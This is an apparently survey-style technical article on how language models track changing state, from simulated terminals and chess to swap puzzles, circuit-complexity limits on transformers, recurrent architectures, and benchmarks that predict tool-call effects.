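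*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares two standard ways of writing this information down. PGN lists the moves, so the model has to replay them to find a position in the middle of a game. FEN describes a single position in one line of text, including castling rights and the other details. If the model prints the position in FEN after every move, it has to apply only one new move each time instead of replaying perhaps 80. It can also continue from the last printed line if the earlier moves drop out of the context window. A plain diagram of the board is less useful because it omits the castling rights. FEN still omits the earlier positions, which a referee needs to decide whether the game can end in a draw by repetition.

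*ChessArena* (2025), in which language models play chess against each other, supplies positions in FEN because a list of moves doesn't directly show where the pieces are. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a third model accurately identified the pieces in these strings. *ChessQA* (2025) tests the harder task of working out a position from moves. It gives a model a starting position and a series of moves and asks for the exact resulting position in FEN.

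Walker and Lyons measured this ability in small networks trained on 10 million human games. After each move, a network had to predict 75 labels, one for each square and 11 for the rest of the state, and a position counted as right only if all 75 were correct. The largest networks, with about 40 million parameters, got 99.95 to 99.99 per cent of positions right in new human games. They got 96.6 to 99.0 per cent right in games of the same length made up of random legal moves. Random games that ran to their natural end were longer and much harder. The best network got about 80 per cent of those positions right, and another got 61.2 per cent, compared with 98.7 per cent on the shorter random games.

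The rules were the same in every test, so part of the accuracy on human games came from the model's familiarity with positions that people tend to reach. Similarly, if a user types commands from a popular tutorial into a simulated terminal, the model may produce the right output without tracking the files, because the tutorial was in its training data.

Three of the four network types that Walker and Lyons tested were recurrent, meaning they carry an internal state forward and update it with each move. The fourth, a transformer, looks back over the earlier moves at every step. The recurrent networks did much better than the transformer at the two smallest sizes, but on human games the difference almost vanished at the largest size.

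### Early sessions with ChatGPT

Radford Neal, a statistician, tried the simulated terminal on 4 December 2022 and posted the transcript on the forum LessWrong. ChatGPT passed several tests like the six commands above. Neal wrote a program that printed "go go", compiled it as `flub/z`, overwrote the source file with a version that printed "Ho Ho", and compiled that as `glik/z`. The first program still printed "go go", and the second printed "Ho Ho". Neal also moved the contents of one directory to another with `mv flub/* xbb`, which doesn't name the files it moves. ChatGPT correctly reported that `flub/z` no longer existed and ran the program from its new location.

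Other commands failed. Neal copied the first 15 characters of the source file, which stop just before "Ho Ho", to a new file and added an ending that would print "veeeeely". The new program should have printed only "veeeeely", but ChatGPT's version printed "go veeeeely". ChatGPT had miscounted the characters, and the "go" came from a version of the file that Neal had already overwritten.

Neal also created four files, `a`, `b`, `c` and `d`, containing the letters A, X, T and H. ChatGPT displayed them correctly at first. When Neal asked for the contents in sorted order, with some files repeated, it printed A, B, B, C, C, D, the file names in capitals. A later `ls -l` left out all four files and listed exactly the eight names in a listing that ChatGPT had printed before Neal created them. A model can save work by reusing an old listing, but it has to add the changes made since.

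One LessWrong commenter compared the simulation to playing the same game with a friend who doesn't bother to take notes. The comparison fits the errors, although a language model, unlike the friend, can reread the whole conversation.

A session with a simulated Python interpreter shows that a wrong answer isn't always a failure to track state. In mathspp's *Simulating the Python REPL inside ChatGPT*, the user set `x = 3` and `y = 15`, and ChatGPT then correctly gave 18 for `x + y` and 3375 for `y ** x`. But when the user asked for the sums of neighbouring numbers from 0 to 9, it stopped at 9 instead of continuing to 17. That calculation didn't depend on anything earlier in the session except an import. To measure state tracking separately, researchers need tasks in which each step is trivial.

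### Boxes, queues and stories

Kim and Schuster designed such a task. A text describes the contents of seven boxes and then up to 12 operations that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. The model must then complete a sentence such as "Box 3 contains". An answer counts as correct only if it lists every object in the box and no others.

"Entity Tracking in Language Models" reports accuracy by the number of operations that affected each box, because a model can get an untouched box right by copying the initial description. This precaution came from a reanalysis of an earlier study, which had seemed to find that the internal values of language models encoded about 75 per cent of states correctly. In 87.6 per cent of that study's cases, the container had kept its initial contents or ended up empty. Accuracy on the remaining cases was 3.1 per cent.

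In the boxes task, GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the initial description. Only GPT-3.5 clearly tracked the changes, and it still gave the full contents correctly in more than a quarter of cases after seven operations on the same box. Its accuracy fell faster when Kim and Schuster added operations such as "Move contents of Box 2 to Box 4", which don't name the objects. Their effect, like that of `mv flub/* xbb`, depends entirely on the state at that moment.

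GPT-3.5, unlike GPT-3, was trained on large amounts of program code, where the value of a variable often depends on distant earlier lines. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) tested this explanation on the same task with several families of open models and found that training on code helped.

Rezaee and colleagues tested somewhat newer models on three small worlds with up to ten updates. In one, three people stand in a line and swap places, and the model has to say whether one is now to the left or right of another. With no swaps, Llama 3 70B was always right. After two swaps it was right 54 per cent of the time, about as often as a baseline that ignored the swaps and answered from the initial order. When it wrote out its reasoning, which gave it a record of intermediate states to work from, its accuracy stayed between 72 and 90 per cent for one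 to ten swaps. GPT-4o scored at least 96 per cent even without written reasoning, though three people can stand in only six possible orders.

Tracking may not be so hard for small models. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, a later study, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) replaced the boxes with short stories in which characters carry up to four objects between rooms or other locations. A model with 410 million parameters matched the accuracy of human readers, and two models with about 70 billion parameters made almost no mistakes at any level of difficulty. Drożdż and Heilbron left out participants who scored below 50 per cent on a task. The remaining 41 of 48 people averaged 75 per cent when they had to write the answer, and the remaining 43 of 48 averaged 79 per cent when they could choose it. Models also did well when the objects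 had invented names, so they weren't just guessing where such an object would usually be.

The stories require less tracking than a terminal does. The models were tested on where one object ended up, and the smaller ones only had to give the right location a higher probability than a wrong one. A simulated `cat` or `ls` has to reproduce everything in a file or directory. The comparison with people also favours the models, which had the whole story available when they answered, while the participants had 40 seconds to read it before answering. Kim and Schuster had argued that a fair comparison would let people reread the text.

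These tests suggest that GPT-3's failures in 2023 were due to the task's format as well as the model's limited ability to track changes. Current models easily track a few objects through a few changes.

### What a model does with a deletion

A correct answer doesn't show whether the model tracked the contents of the boxes throughout or worked them out only when asked. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the boxes task to look for this tracking inside CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. They trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a network's internal values.

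In CodeLlama, probes that predicted the location of every object, whichever box the question named, were right less than 30 per cent of the time for objects mentioned in the text, against about 12 per cent for guessing. Probes that predicted only whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The models therefore seem to gather the facts about one box when the question names it, rather than keep a complete account of all the boxes. If models simulate terminals the same way, they search through the earlier commands again for each `cat`.

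Tang and colleagues also found that the models handle removal crudely. They mark the removed object's name, which makes them less likely to mention that object in any box. The original task doesn't expose this weakness, because every object in it exists only once. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote three new kinds of problem, 300 of each. The table gives the share of cases in which the object wrongly vanished from the box that contained it, next to a similar situation in a terminal, which they didn't test.

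| Problem with boxes | Similar situation in a terminal | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an object from a box that doesn't contain it | Try to delete a file in the wrong directory | 84% | 49% |
| Remove one of two identical objects in different boxes | Delete one of two files with the same name in different directories | 56% | 27% |
| Remove an object, then put it in another box | Delete a file, then create it again elsewhere | 62% | 1% |

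To check that the mark caused these errors, Tang and colleagues erased it from the network's internal values. In CodeLlama, this restored the missing object in 66 per cent of the failures of the first kind and 73 per cent of the second. It worked in only 24 per cent of failures where the text had removed an object and put it back, a case in which the model also has to get the order of the two operations right. The larger model almost never failed on those problems, so at least one of these weaknesses shrinks with size. Both models are much older than the best current ones, which may handle deletions differently.

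### Thousands of updates

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests recent models on much longer sequences. Each problem in its benchmark, StateBench, contains between 8 and 64,000 assignments to a set of variables, and the model must give their final values. The same problem can appear in six text formats, including one in which the user types numbers into spreadsheet cells and copies cells to other cells, much as `cp` copies files.

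StateBench starts with sequences that mix overwrites ("set b to 37") with swaps of two variables, then makes easier versions of them. If a swap would change b from 10 to 37, one version replaces it with "add 27 to b" and another with "set b to 37". The final values are the same, so any difference in accuracy comes from the kind of update. In the easiest version, the variables keep their initial values throughout.

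Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, did well on constants and overwrites. On additions and swaps, their accuracy fell to chance once the text reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Changes to a variable before its last overwrite don't matter, so for overwrites the model only has to find the last one. With additions, every step since the last overwrite contributes to the answer, and with swaps the model also has to follow a value from one variable to another.

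Terminal sessions contain both kinds of update. The command `echo blue > a.txt` overwrites the file, while adding one to a number stored in a file depends on the old number. Swapping the names of two files takes three `mv` commands, and the result depends on what each file contained. To see how common such dependence is in real code, the study counted the steps at which changing a variable's value could alter a program's final output. In a collection of short Python functions, many had very few such steps and many others had a great many.

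Wording also affects the results. Small open models that scored almost perfectly on the easiest problems in one format scored close to chance when the same problems described spreadsheet cells. Even models with 7 billion parameters did better on long sequences in the more familiar format. A low score on a simulated terminal may therefore partly reflect how the transcript presents the commands.

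## How much state a transformer can compute in one pass

Recent models handle long runs of overwrites well but can only guess the result of long runs of swaps. Part of the reason may be how a transformer computes. In each of its layers, every position in the text gathers information from earlier positions, an operation called attention, combines it with its own and passes the result to the next layer. All positions do this at once, so the model can carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps, roughly one per layer, before it chooses the next token. Many models with about 7 billion parameters have 32 layers, and Llama 3.1 70B has 80. A longer transcript adds positions, which work in parallel, but no layers. An operating system that receives a thousand commands, by contrast, carries out a thousand steps one after another.

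Cached calculations don't remove the limit. Suppose the model has worked out the state of the files after the tenth command, and the result is in layer 12. A later position can use it only from layer 13 onwards. If layer 13 applies the eleventh command, the new result is available only from layer 14. Each such update moves the state deeper, until no layers are left. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) adds that a state in the deeper layers is harder for the network to use.

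Tracking a state one update at a time would therefore fail after a few dozen updates. Some systems allow a shortcut.

### A register, a light switch and five cups

A register holds one value, and each write replaces it, as when a user only ever overwrites a file. A transformer needs only one layer to find the latest write, because attention can compare all the writes at once and give the latest one the most weight.

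A light switch works differently, because every press affects its final state. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses it as an example of a counter modulo 2, which records only whether the number of presses is odd or even. The order of the presses makes no difference, so a network can count them in parallel and then check whether the total is odd. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives an eight-layer construction that does this for any number of presses.

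Now suppose five cups, A to E, stand in positions 1 to 5, and someone swaps them two at a time.

| Step | Positions swapped | Cups in positions 1 to 5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 | 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 3 | 2 and 5 | C A E D B |
| 4 | 2 and 4 | C D E A B |

Cup A ends up in position 4. The last swap alone isn't enough to work this out, since it shows only that the cup now in position 4 came from position 2. Counting the swaps isn't enough either, because their order matters. If steps 1 and 2 were reversed, the swaps would be the same, but cup A would end up in position 3.

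Combining the swaps in groups is still faster than following them one by one. Steps 1 and 2 together move the cup in position 1 to position 5, the one in 5 to 3, and the one in 3 to 1. Steps 3 and 4 together move the cup in position 2 to position 5, the one in 5 to 4, and the one in 4 to 2. Neither calculation depends on the other's result, so a network can do both at once. A second round combines the two results, so that cup A goes from 1 to 5 and then from 5 to 4. Four swaps take two rounds, eight take three, and 1,024 take ten. The number of rounds grows slowly, with the base-2 logarithm of the number of swaps, but a transformer's depth is fixed.

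These toy examples matter because larger systems contain them. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that a chain of simple parts can simulate any system with a finite number of states. The parts are registers, counters modulo a prime number, and shuffles that don't reduce to anything simpler.

### Shallow circuits and Barrington's theorem

Whether five cups have a shortcut as good as the light switch's is a question about circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Two classes of problems matter here:

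- TC0 contains the yes-or-no problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with gates that count. Each gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1.
- NC1 contains the problems that circuits can solve with gates of at most two inputs, if the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length.

In both classes, the number of gates can grow at most polynomially with the input length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most theorists believe NC1 is larger, but nobody has proved it.

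*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. Attention adds up and compares many numbers at once. Counting gates can do this in a few levels, so a fixed stack of layers becomes a circuit of fixed depth. The proof assumes that the number of bits in each internal value grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

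David Barrington's theorem, from the 1980s, implies that any problem in NC1 can be rewritten as a series of shuffles of five cups, whose final order gives the answer. The main trick is a way to compute "x and y" using two shuffles, P and Q. The series runs P, Q, reverse of P, reverse of Q, but it includes P and its reverse only if x is true, and Q and its reverse only if y is true. If x is false, only Q and its reverse remain, and they cancel out. The same happens to P if y is false. If both are true, all four shuffles remain, and the cups end up rearranged as long as P and Q give different results in different orders. With five cups, P and Q can be chosen so that this rearrangement is again a shuffle of the same type, so the trick can be nested inside itself to build longer formulas. With four cups or fewer, enough nesting always leaves the cups where they started.

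Together, the two theorems imply that no transformer of fixed depth can track arbitrary shuffles of five cups at every length unless TC0 and NC1 are the same class. If such a transformer existed, a constant-depth circuit in TC0 could do the same, and by Barrington's theorem TC0 circuits could then solve every problem in NC1.

A proof that the classes differ seems far off. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) describes the lack of general lower bounds against TC0 as a central open problem, and no one has proved strong ones even for circuits with three levels of counting gates. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* (November 2026) still has to assume that the classes differ.

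Merrill and colleagues showed that some familiar tasks are as hard as tracking the cups. One is tracking a chess position from notation that gives only the start and end squares of each move. They found a series of 12 moves, half of them a king stepping back and forth, that makes two pieces trade places. Repeating such series can shuffle five pieces in any way, so this task is at least as hard as the cups task. Notation that also names the piece may make it easier. Tracking the boxes in Kim and Schuster's test, as usually worded, isn't as hard. Neither is tracking the three people who swap places in Rezaee and colleagues' test, because three objects are too few.

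### How far a fixed depth reaches

The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, but every actual session ends. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, asked how many layers a transformer needs for a given length. They proved that

$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers are enough to track any system with a fixed, finite number of states over $n$ input symbols. The construction combines neighbouring updates in pairs, then pairs of pairs, as in the cup example. By this formula, 32 layers can handle 64 symbols and 80 layers can handle 262,144. (The paper itself gives 107 and about 440,000, which leaves out the rounding up.) A command such as `mv b.txt c.txt` takes several tokens, so the corresponding number of commands is smaller.

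A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't mean that training will find them, so Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers on shuffles of five objects. They gave networks with between 6 and 24 layers 100 million sequences and recorded the longest length $n$ at which each depth $d$ still reached 95 per cent accuracy. The results lay close to the line

$$d = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8$$

On this line, 6 layers are enough for about 23 shuffles and 24 layers for about 310. Widening the network helped far less. With 6 layers, each doubling of the width added about seven shuffles.

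A transformer can also gain depth by running the same layers several times. The 2025 proof includes a version that repeats a block of eight layers more times for longer inputs. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* points out that looping lets a model track a state further, but not indefinitely, because each input still gets a limited number of repetitions.

### Writing the state down

A model can perform many more sequential steps if it writes out intermediate results before answering. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the bottom layer can use results from the top layer of earlier passes. For the cups, the model can write "C B A D E" after the first swap, "C B E D A" after the second, and so on. Each line then depends only on the previous line and one swap, so computing it takes only a few layers, however long the session is.

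The number of written steps has to keep up with the length of the history. According to Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, a slightly generalized transformer can track any finite-state system if it takes a number of steps proportional to the input length. If the number of steps may grow polynomially with the input length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. But if it grows only logarithmically, the model stays within TC0. Adding layers is much more efficient, since depth that grows logarithmically is enough to track the cups. A thousand swaps need some 45 layers by the formula above, or about a thousand written lines.

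In a simulated terminal, commands such as `mv` print nothing, so the visible replies don't include these lines. The model can write them only in a hidden scratchpad.

Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, measured how much a transformer depends on such printouts during training. They turned shuffles of five variables into Python sessions of 64 commands, with print statements that revealed part of the state, and trained Qwen3-0.6B to predict the text. The model learned to track single swaps when a print followed every command, but its accuracy fell quickly as prints were reduced from every command to every fourth. When each command shuffled all five variables arbitrarily, the model failed if prints did not follow every command. Ordinary terminal logs also show the state only sparsely, because people rarely list their files after every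 command.

### What small transformers learn to do

In 2022, Othello-GPT provided early evidence of what a trained transformer does compute, rather than what one could. It was a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could read the contents of each square from its internal values, and editing those values changed the moves it predicted as legal. The network had therefore formed a usable representation of the board without ever seeing one. A 2024 analysis argued that it computed this board with many separate rules of thumb rather than one general procedure. An Othello game has at most 60 moves, so the experiment doesn't conflict with a theorem about sequences of unlimited length.

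Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, investigated which procedure models use to track state. They generated a million sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects and trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, most of them already trained on ordinary text, to give the order of the objects after every shuffle. They then compared the models with four methods a transformer might use. The first follows the shuffles one by one, the second solves the whole sequence in a constant number of layers, and the third combines neighbouring shuffles in ever larger groups. The fourth also combines groups, but first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. This is the same as the light-switch problem, and it rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders of five objects.

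The trained models used one of the two grouping methods. Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step tracking or of a constant-depth solution, although such a solution exists for three objects.

The researchers trained probes to read the current order from each layer. The number of positions at which a probe could read the order grew roughly exponentially with depth, as it should if each layer doubles the size of the groups of shuffles. If a model followed the shuffles one by one, each further layer would add only a few positions. In some models, a probe could detect from early layers whether the number of swaps was odd or even, well before the full order was readable. In others, this information appeared only in the last layer or not at all.

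A second test changed the first shuffle in a sequence, which changed the model's final answer, and then copied internal values from the original run into the altered one. If this restored the original answer, the copied values must have carried the information about that shuffle. In deeper layers, copying values from the early positions had no effect, because the model had already moved their information to later positions. The number of early positions with no effect grew exponentially from layer to layer, as expected if the model uses one of the grouping methods.

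Attention patterns also supported the distinction. Attention heads select which earlier positions a model uses. In the models that first checked for odd or even, some heads concentrated on shuffles made of an odd number of swaps, while the plain grouping models had no such heads. Both types were almost perfect up to about the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly, but the plain grouping models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences.

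Which method a model learned depended partly on chance. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, and changing only the order of the training examples could change the result. Li and colleagues could also get models to use the parity shortcut by first training them to predict whether the number of swaps was odd or even.

These tests rule out some explanations more firmly than they confirm any one, because a different method could leave similar traces. The networks were also small and trained on this task alone. It is unknown whether large chatbots use the same grouping when they track files. Tang and colleagues found that models gather facts about a box only when a question names it, which is at least consistent with models not tracking state step by step.

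### Networks that carry a state forward

A recurrent network updates a stored state with each token, so every new swap adds another sequential step. This lets a single layer track five cups through any number of swaps. However, classic recurrent networks are slower to train than transformers because they must compute each state before starting the next, while a transformer processes all the positions of a text at once during training.

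State-space models such as S4 and Mamba carry a state forward, but restrict the updates so that hardware can still process them in parallel. Merrill and colleagues proved that these restrictions leave S4 and Mamba in TC0, along with transformers. In Mamba, for example, each update multiplies every stored number by its own factor and adds a new term. It can't move a number from one position to another, so a single layer has no direct way to represent a swap.

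The experiments used three tasks, each with 60 possible updates. On shuffles of five objects, a one-layer recurrent network was enough at every length tested, while transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, even at lengths of only about 20 updates. The same happened on a second task, where order also matters but constant-depth circuits can solve the problem. Either these networks can't represent the constant-depth solution, or they don't learn it in training.

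A later design allows swaps without giving up parallel training. DeltaNet stores a matrix $H$ and updates it by

$$H_i = (I - \beta_i k_i k_i^\top)H_{i-1} + \beta_i k_i v_i^\top$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, the vector $k_i$ has length 1 and selects what to change, $v_i$ is the new content, and $\beta_i$ sets the strength of the change. If $k_i$ points to one row of the matrix and $\beta_i = 1$, the update erases that row and writes $v_i$ in its place, so DeltaNet has a register. With $\beta_i = 2$ and $v_i = 0$, the same update reverses the sign of the row, which gives a light switch. And if $k_i$ is $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ on two rows, it exchanges them:

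$$I - 2k_ik_i^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The original DeltaNet kept $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1, which ruled out both the sign change and the swap. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024), by Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues, extended the range to 2. The factor $1-\beta_i$, an eigenvalue of the update matrix, can then be negative.

On the Python sessions with five variables, Siems and colleagues found that only the DeltaNet with the wider range learned to track the state reliably. It still worked on sessions of 128 commands with a print after every 16, although its training sessions had at most 64 commands and a print at least every eight. One attention-like unit in layer 12 did the tracking, with $\beta$ close to 2 for most commands. Restricting that unit to the old range ruined the predictions, while restricting any other unit made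 no difference.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* compared the designs on longer sequences, using networks with 275 million parameters trained on 8 to 256 updates. Gated DeltaNet, a version that can also let old content fade, stayed accurate on overwrites and additions at up to 64,000 updates. On swaps, the version with the wider range worked up to about ten times the training length, while the one with the narrower range failed just beyond the training length. Transformers learned overwrites but couldn't handle them at 64,000 updates, and they didn't fully learn swaps even at their training lengths.

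The narrower version's success on additions was unexpected because Grazzi and colleagues had proved that such networks can't even track whether a light switch is on or off. Their proof assumes exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* constructs a network that uses this rounding to alternate between two states.

A network that tracks swaps perfectly can still fail to simulate real software. Siems and colleagues describe a program that swaps two variables only if a random number is below one half. The transcript shows the command but not its result, so a simulator has to track both possible orders, each with a probability of 0.5, until a later printout shows which is correct. Calls to outside services and conditions on hidden data create the same uncertainty. Siems and colleagues showed that in networks such as DeltaNet, the natural way of storing these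 probabilities can make the stored values shrink exponentially towards zero. A classic recurrent network can avoid this by rescaling them at each step.

### Short sessions and simple updates

The theorem explains few of the failures seen in simulated terminals. Most commands in a typical session create, overwrite or display a file, so a model can usually work out the correct output by finding the latest relevant command. When ChatGPT printed the names of files instead of their contents for Neal, the session involved four small files, each written once. Llama 3 70B lost track of three people after two swaps, even though its 80 layers are enough in principle to track many thousands of swaps.

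Results on open models suggest a problem with learning. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* tested two 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a transformer and a hybrid that includes Gated DeltaNet layers with the wider range. Both solved only about 90 per cent of the overwrite problems and did no better than chance on swaps at any length tested, though the shortest problems in the benchmark have only eight updates. The hybrid has the parts it needs for swaps, so its architecture can't be the reason it failed. Ordinary training text may give a model too little practice at tracking swaps.

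Transformers also seem to need more training examples than recurrent networks. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers tend to learn a separate solution for each sequence length, while recurrent networks apply what they learn at one length to others. A transformer that handles sessions of ten commands may therefore need more examples to handle sessions of thirty.

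The boundary between TC0 and NC1 doesn't match the results, even on very long inputs. On StateBench, the four commercial models fell to chance on additions as well as swaps, but additions modulo a fixed number are in TC0, and an idealized transformer can track them at any length with a fixed number of layers. The theoretical limit also depends on how precisely the network stores its numbers. Under stricter and perhaps more realistic assumptions, a transformer can't track every system made of registers, let alone counters.

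The theorem could matter for an agent that runs thousands of commands in a simulated terminal, renaming files and updating counters. A real file system also has no fixed limit on the number of files. The finite-state theory leaves this out, and it can only make tracking harder. But some errors in shorter sessions have nothing to do with tracking. For example, a perfect record of every file would not have stopped ChatGPT from miscounting the 15 characters that Neal asked it to copy.

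## Predicting the effect of a single action

Researchers measure errors like ChatGPT's miscount separately from failures to track state by giving the model the complete current state $s$ and one action $a$, then asking for the next state, $T(s, a)$. The model doesn't have to reconstruct the state from a history, and each question starts from a correct state, so a mistake can't affect later answers as it can in a real session.

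### Sinks, cups and GPT-4

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) collected 76,369 transitions from 31 small text games about everyday science for *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* Each prompt lists the game's objects and their properties, such as temperature or whether they are open. It then gives an action, usually with the game's rules, and the model must predict the state one step later.

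Some changes follow directly from the action, while others happen by themselves. Suppose a cup stands in a sink and the player turns on the sink. The direct effect is that the sink is now on. The game then fills the cup with water, although the player did nothing to the cup. With $c$ for the rules, the two stages are

$$s^{\text{act}} = F_{\text{act}}(c, s, a), \qquad s' = F_{\text{env}}(c, s^{\text{act}})$$

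A terminal also has both kinds of change. A program running in the background may keep adding lines to a log file while the user types unrelated commands.

GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 77.1 per cent of the direct changes and 49.7 per cent of the changes that the game made by itself. When it had to predict both in one step, its best score was 59.9 per cent, and it often failed to change properties that it could update correctly when predicting only the game's own changes. It handled simple on/off properties well. Most errors involved properties that required arithmetic, such as temperature, or common sense and scientific knowledge, such as a camera's settings or whether a bulb in a circuit lights up. Without the written rules, it predicted no more than 24.4 per cent of the game's own changes correctly.

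Four of the researchers also did the task, on transitions from the five games where GPT-4 was weakest. They averaged 80 per cent, against 49 per cent for GPT-4. The choice of games made the comparison favour the people, but their score shows that the answers could be worked out from the prompt.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of language world models, cites these results as establishing that prompted language models are unreliable simulators. The results come from a version of GPT-4 released in early 2024, so they can't establish how current models perform. A comparison of two answer formats is still useful for interpreting later tests. GPT-4 either wrote out the whole new state or listed only what changed. The table shows its accuracy on direct effects with human-written rules.

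| What GPT-4 had to write | Something changes | Nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole new state | 77.1% | 77.5% |
| Only the differences | 68.4% | 90.2% |

When GPT-4 wrote out the whole state, direct changes were no harder to predict than cases where nothing changed. They were harder, by 22 points, only when it listed just the differences. The correct list is empty if nothing changes, so there is little to get wrong, while copying the properties of about ten objects gives a model many chances to make mistakes.

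### Training on changed and unchanged cases

In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with only 1.5 billion parameters on the same games. They first trained it to imitate 4,237 correct answers from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, and then used reinforcement learning. The small model wrote five answers to each question, a program compared them with the true next state, and the training made the better ones more likely.

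| Model | Nothing changes | Something changes | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model after imitation | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| With reinforcement learning, all-or-nothing reward | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| With reinforcement learning, partial-credit reward | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4 | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

The small model almost matched GPT-4 overall but was far behind on cases where something changed. These averages imply that nothing changed in about 59 per cent of the test cases, so a program that always answered "nothing changes" would have scored about 59 per cent.

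The partial-credit reward was

$$R = 0.1\,\text{acc}_{\text{all}} + 1.0\,\text{acc}_{\text{changed}} + 0.2\,\mathbf{1}[\text{all correct}]$$

where the first two terms are the model's accuracy over all properties and over the properties that should change. Although most of the weight was on changes, this reward improved accuracy on changed cases by less than one point over the all-or-nothing version.

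In more than 85 per cent of the transitions available for training, the action changed nothing, and Wu and colleagues discarded most of these. Keeping more of them made predictions more accurate when nothing changed but less accurate when something did.

The method also worked on recorded web pages, where the model had to list the page elements that would change after a click. The model's F1 score, which penalizes both wrong predictions and missed changes, rose from 50 to 65 per cent.

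### State, call and source code

*EnvSimBench* applies the single-step test to software. Its 400 samples come from 167 small Python environments, such as a system for managing mutual funds. An AI agent used the tools in these environments while a program recorded the state before and after every call. A model must predict the result of a call from the complete state before it, the call and the tool's source code, without runtime inputs such as the clock.

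The model writes the reply that an agent would see, $\hat o$, and a list of changes to the state, $\hat\Delta$. Each item in the list adds, modifies or deletes something at a particular place in the state. Two scores compare these answers with the results of running the code:

$$\text{FM} = \mathbf{1}[\hat o = o], \qquad \text{CM} = \mathbf{1}[\text{Apply}(s, \hat\Delta) = s']$$

Feedback Match (FM) is 1 if the predicted reply is identical to the real one and 0 otherwise. To compute Config Match (CM), the program applies the predicted changes to the old state. CM is 1 if the result is identical to the real new state and 0 otherwise.

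The benchmark's main test covered seven large models with their reasoning modes switched off. On the 100 samples that leave the state unchanged, they scored 99 or 100 per cent on Config Match. On the 300 that change it, scores ranged from 10.0 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 23.0 per cent (Qwen3.5-397B-A17B), and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 22.7 per cent. *EnvSimBench* calls this drop the "state-change cliff".

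The models predicted replies much better than states. On calls that changed something, five of the seven models predicted the exact reply 64 to 82 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 scored 12 and 21 per cent, largely because they often returned a bare message such as "Security not found" without the structured record that should have contained it.

A larger set has 1,300 samples, 100 for each number of changes from 0 to 12. The table averages the seven models' results. For comparison, its last column shows $0.68^k$, the chance of getting all $k$ changes right if a model gets each one right 68 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

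| Changes to the state | Exact reply | Exact new state | Lowest and highest model | Expected at 68% per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 100% | 98–100% | – |
| 1 | 77% | 68% | 53–81% | 68% |
| 2 | 76% | 35% | 22–39% | 46% |
| 3 | 77% | 23% | 0–30% | 31% |
| 4 | 68% | 16% | 11–19% | 21% |
| 5 | 66% | 4% | 1–6% | 15% |
| 6 | 62% | 6% | 3–9% | 10% |
| 7 | 58% | 19% | 6–24% | 7% |
| 8 | 45% | 3% | 0–7% | 5% |
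| 9 | 27% | 2% | 0–6% | 3% |
| 10 | 42% | 4% | 1–7% | 2% |
| 11 | 33% | 5% | 0–8% | 1% |
| 12 | 42% | 5% | 0–10% | 1% |

Replies followed a different pattern from states. Models wrote the exact reply less often when a call changed nothing than when it changed one to three things, probably because a call that only reads has to return data, while an update often returns a short confirmation.

Switching on the reasoning modes made little difference except for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose Config Match on the 300 state-changing samples of the original set rose from 10 to 19 per cent. No other model gained more than 2.4 points. With reasoning on, scores ranged from 19.0 to 24.7 per cent.

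### A right reply with a wrong update

One sample comes from a service that checks one-time passwords, the short codes people type to log in. The call `verify_otp` should change five fields: a verification flag, the time of the verification, a field about the attempt, a flag marking the code as used, and a session field.

| Model | Exact reply? | Fields right | Fields wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
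| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Yes | 4 of 5 | Time |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 3 of 5 | Time, attempt |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Yes | 3 of 5 | Time, session |
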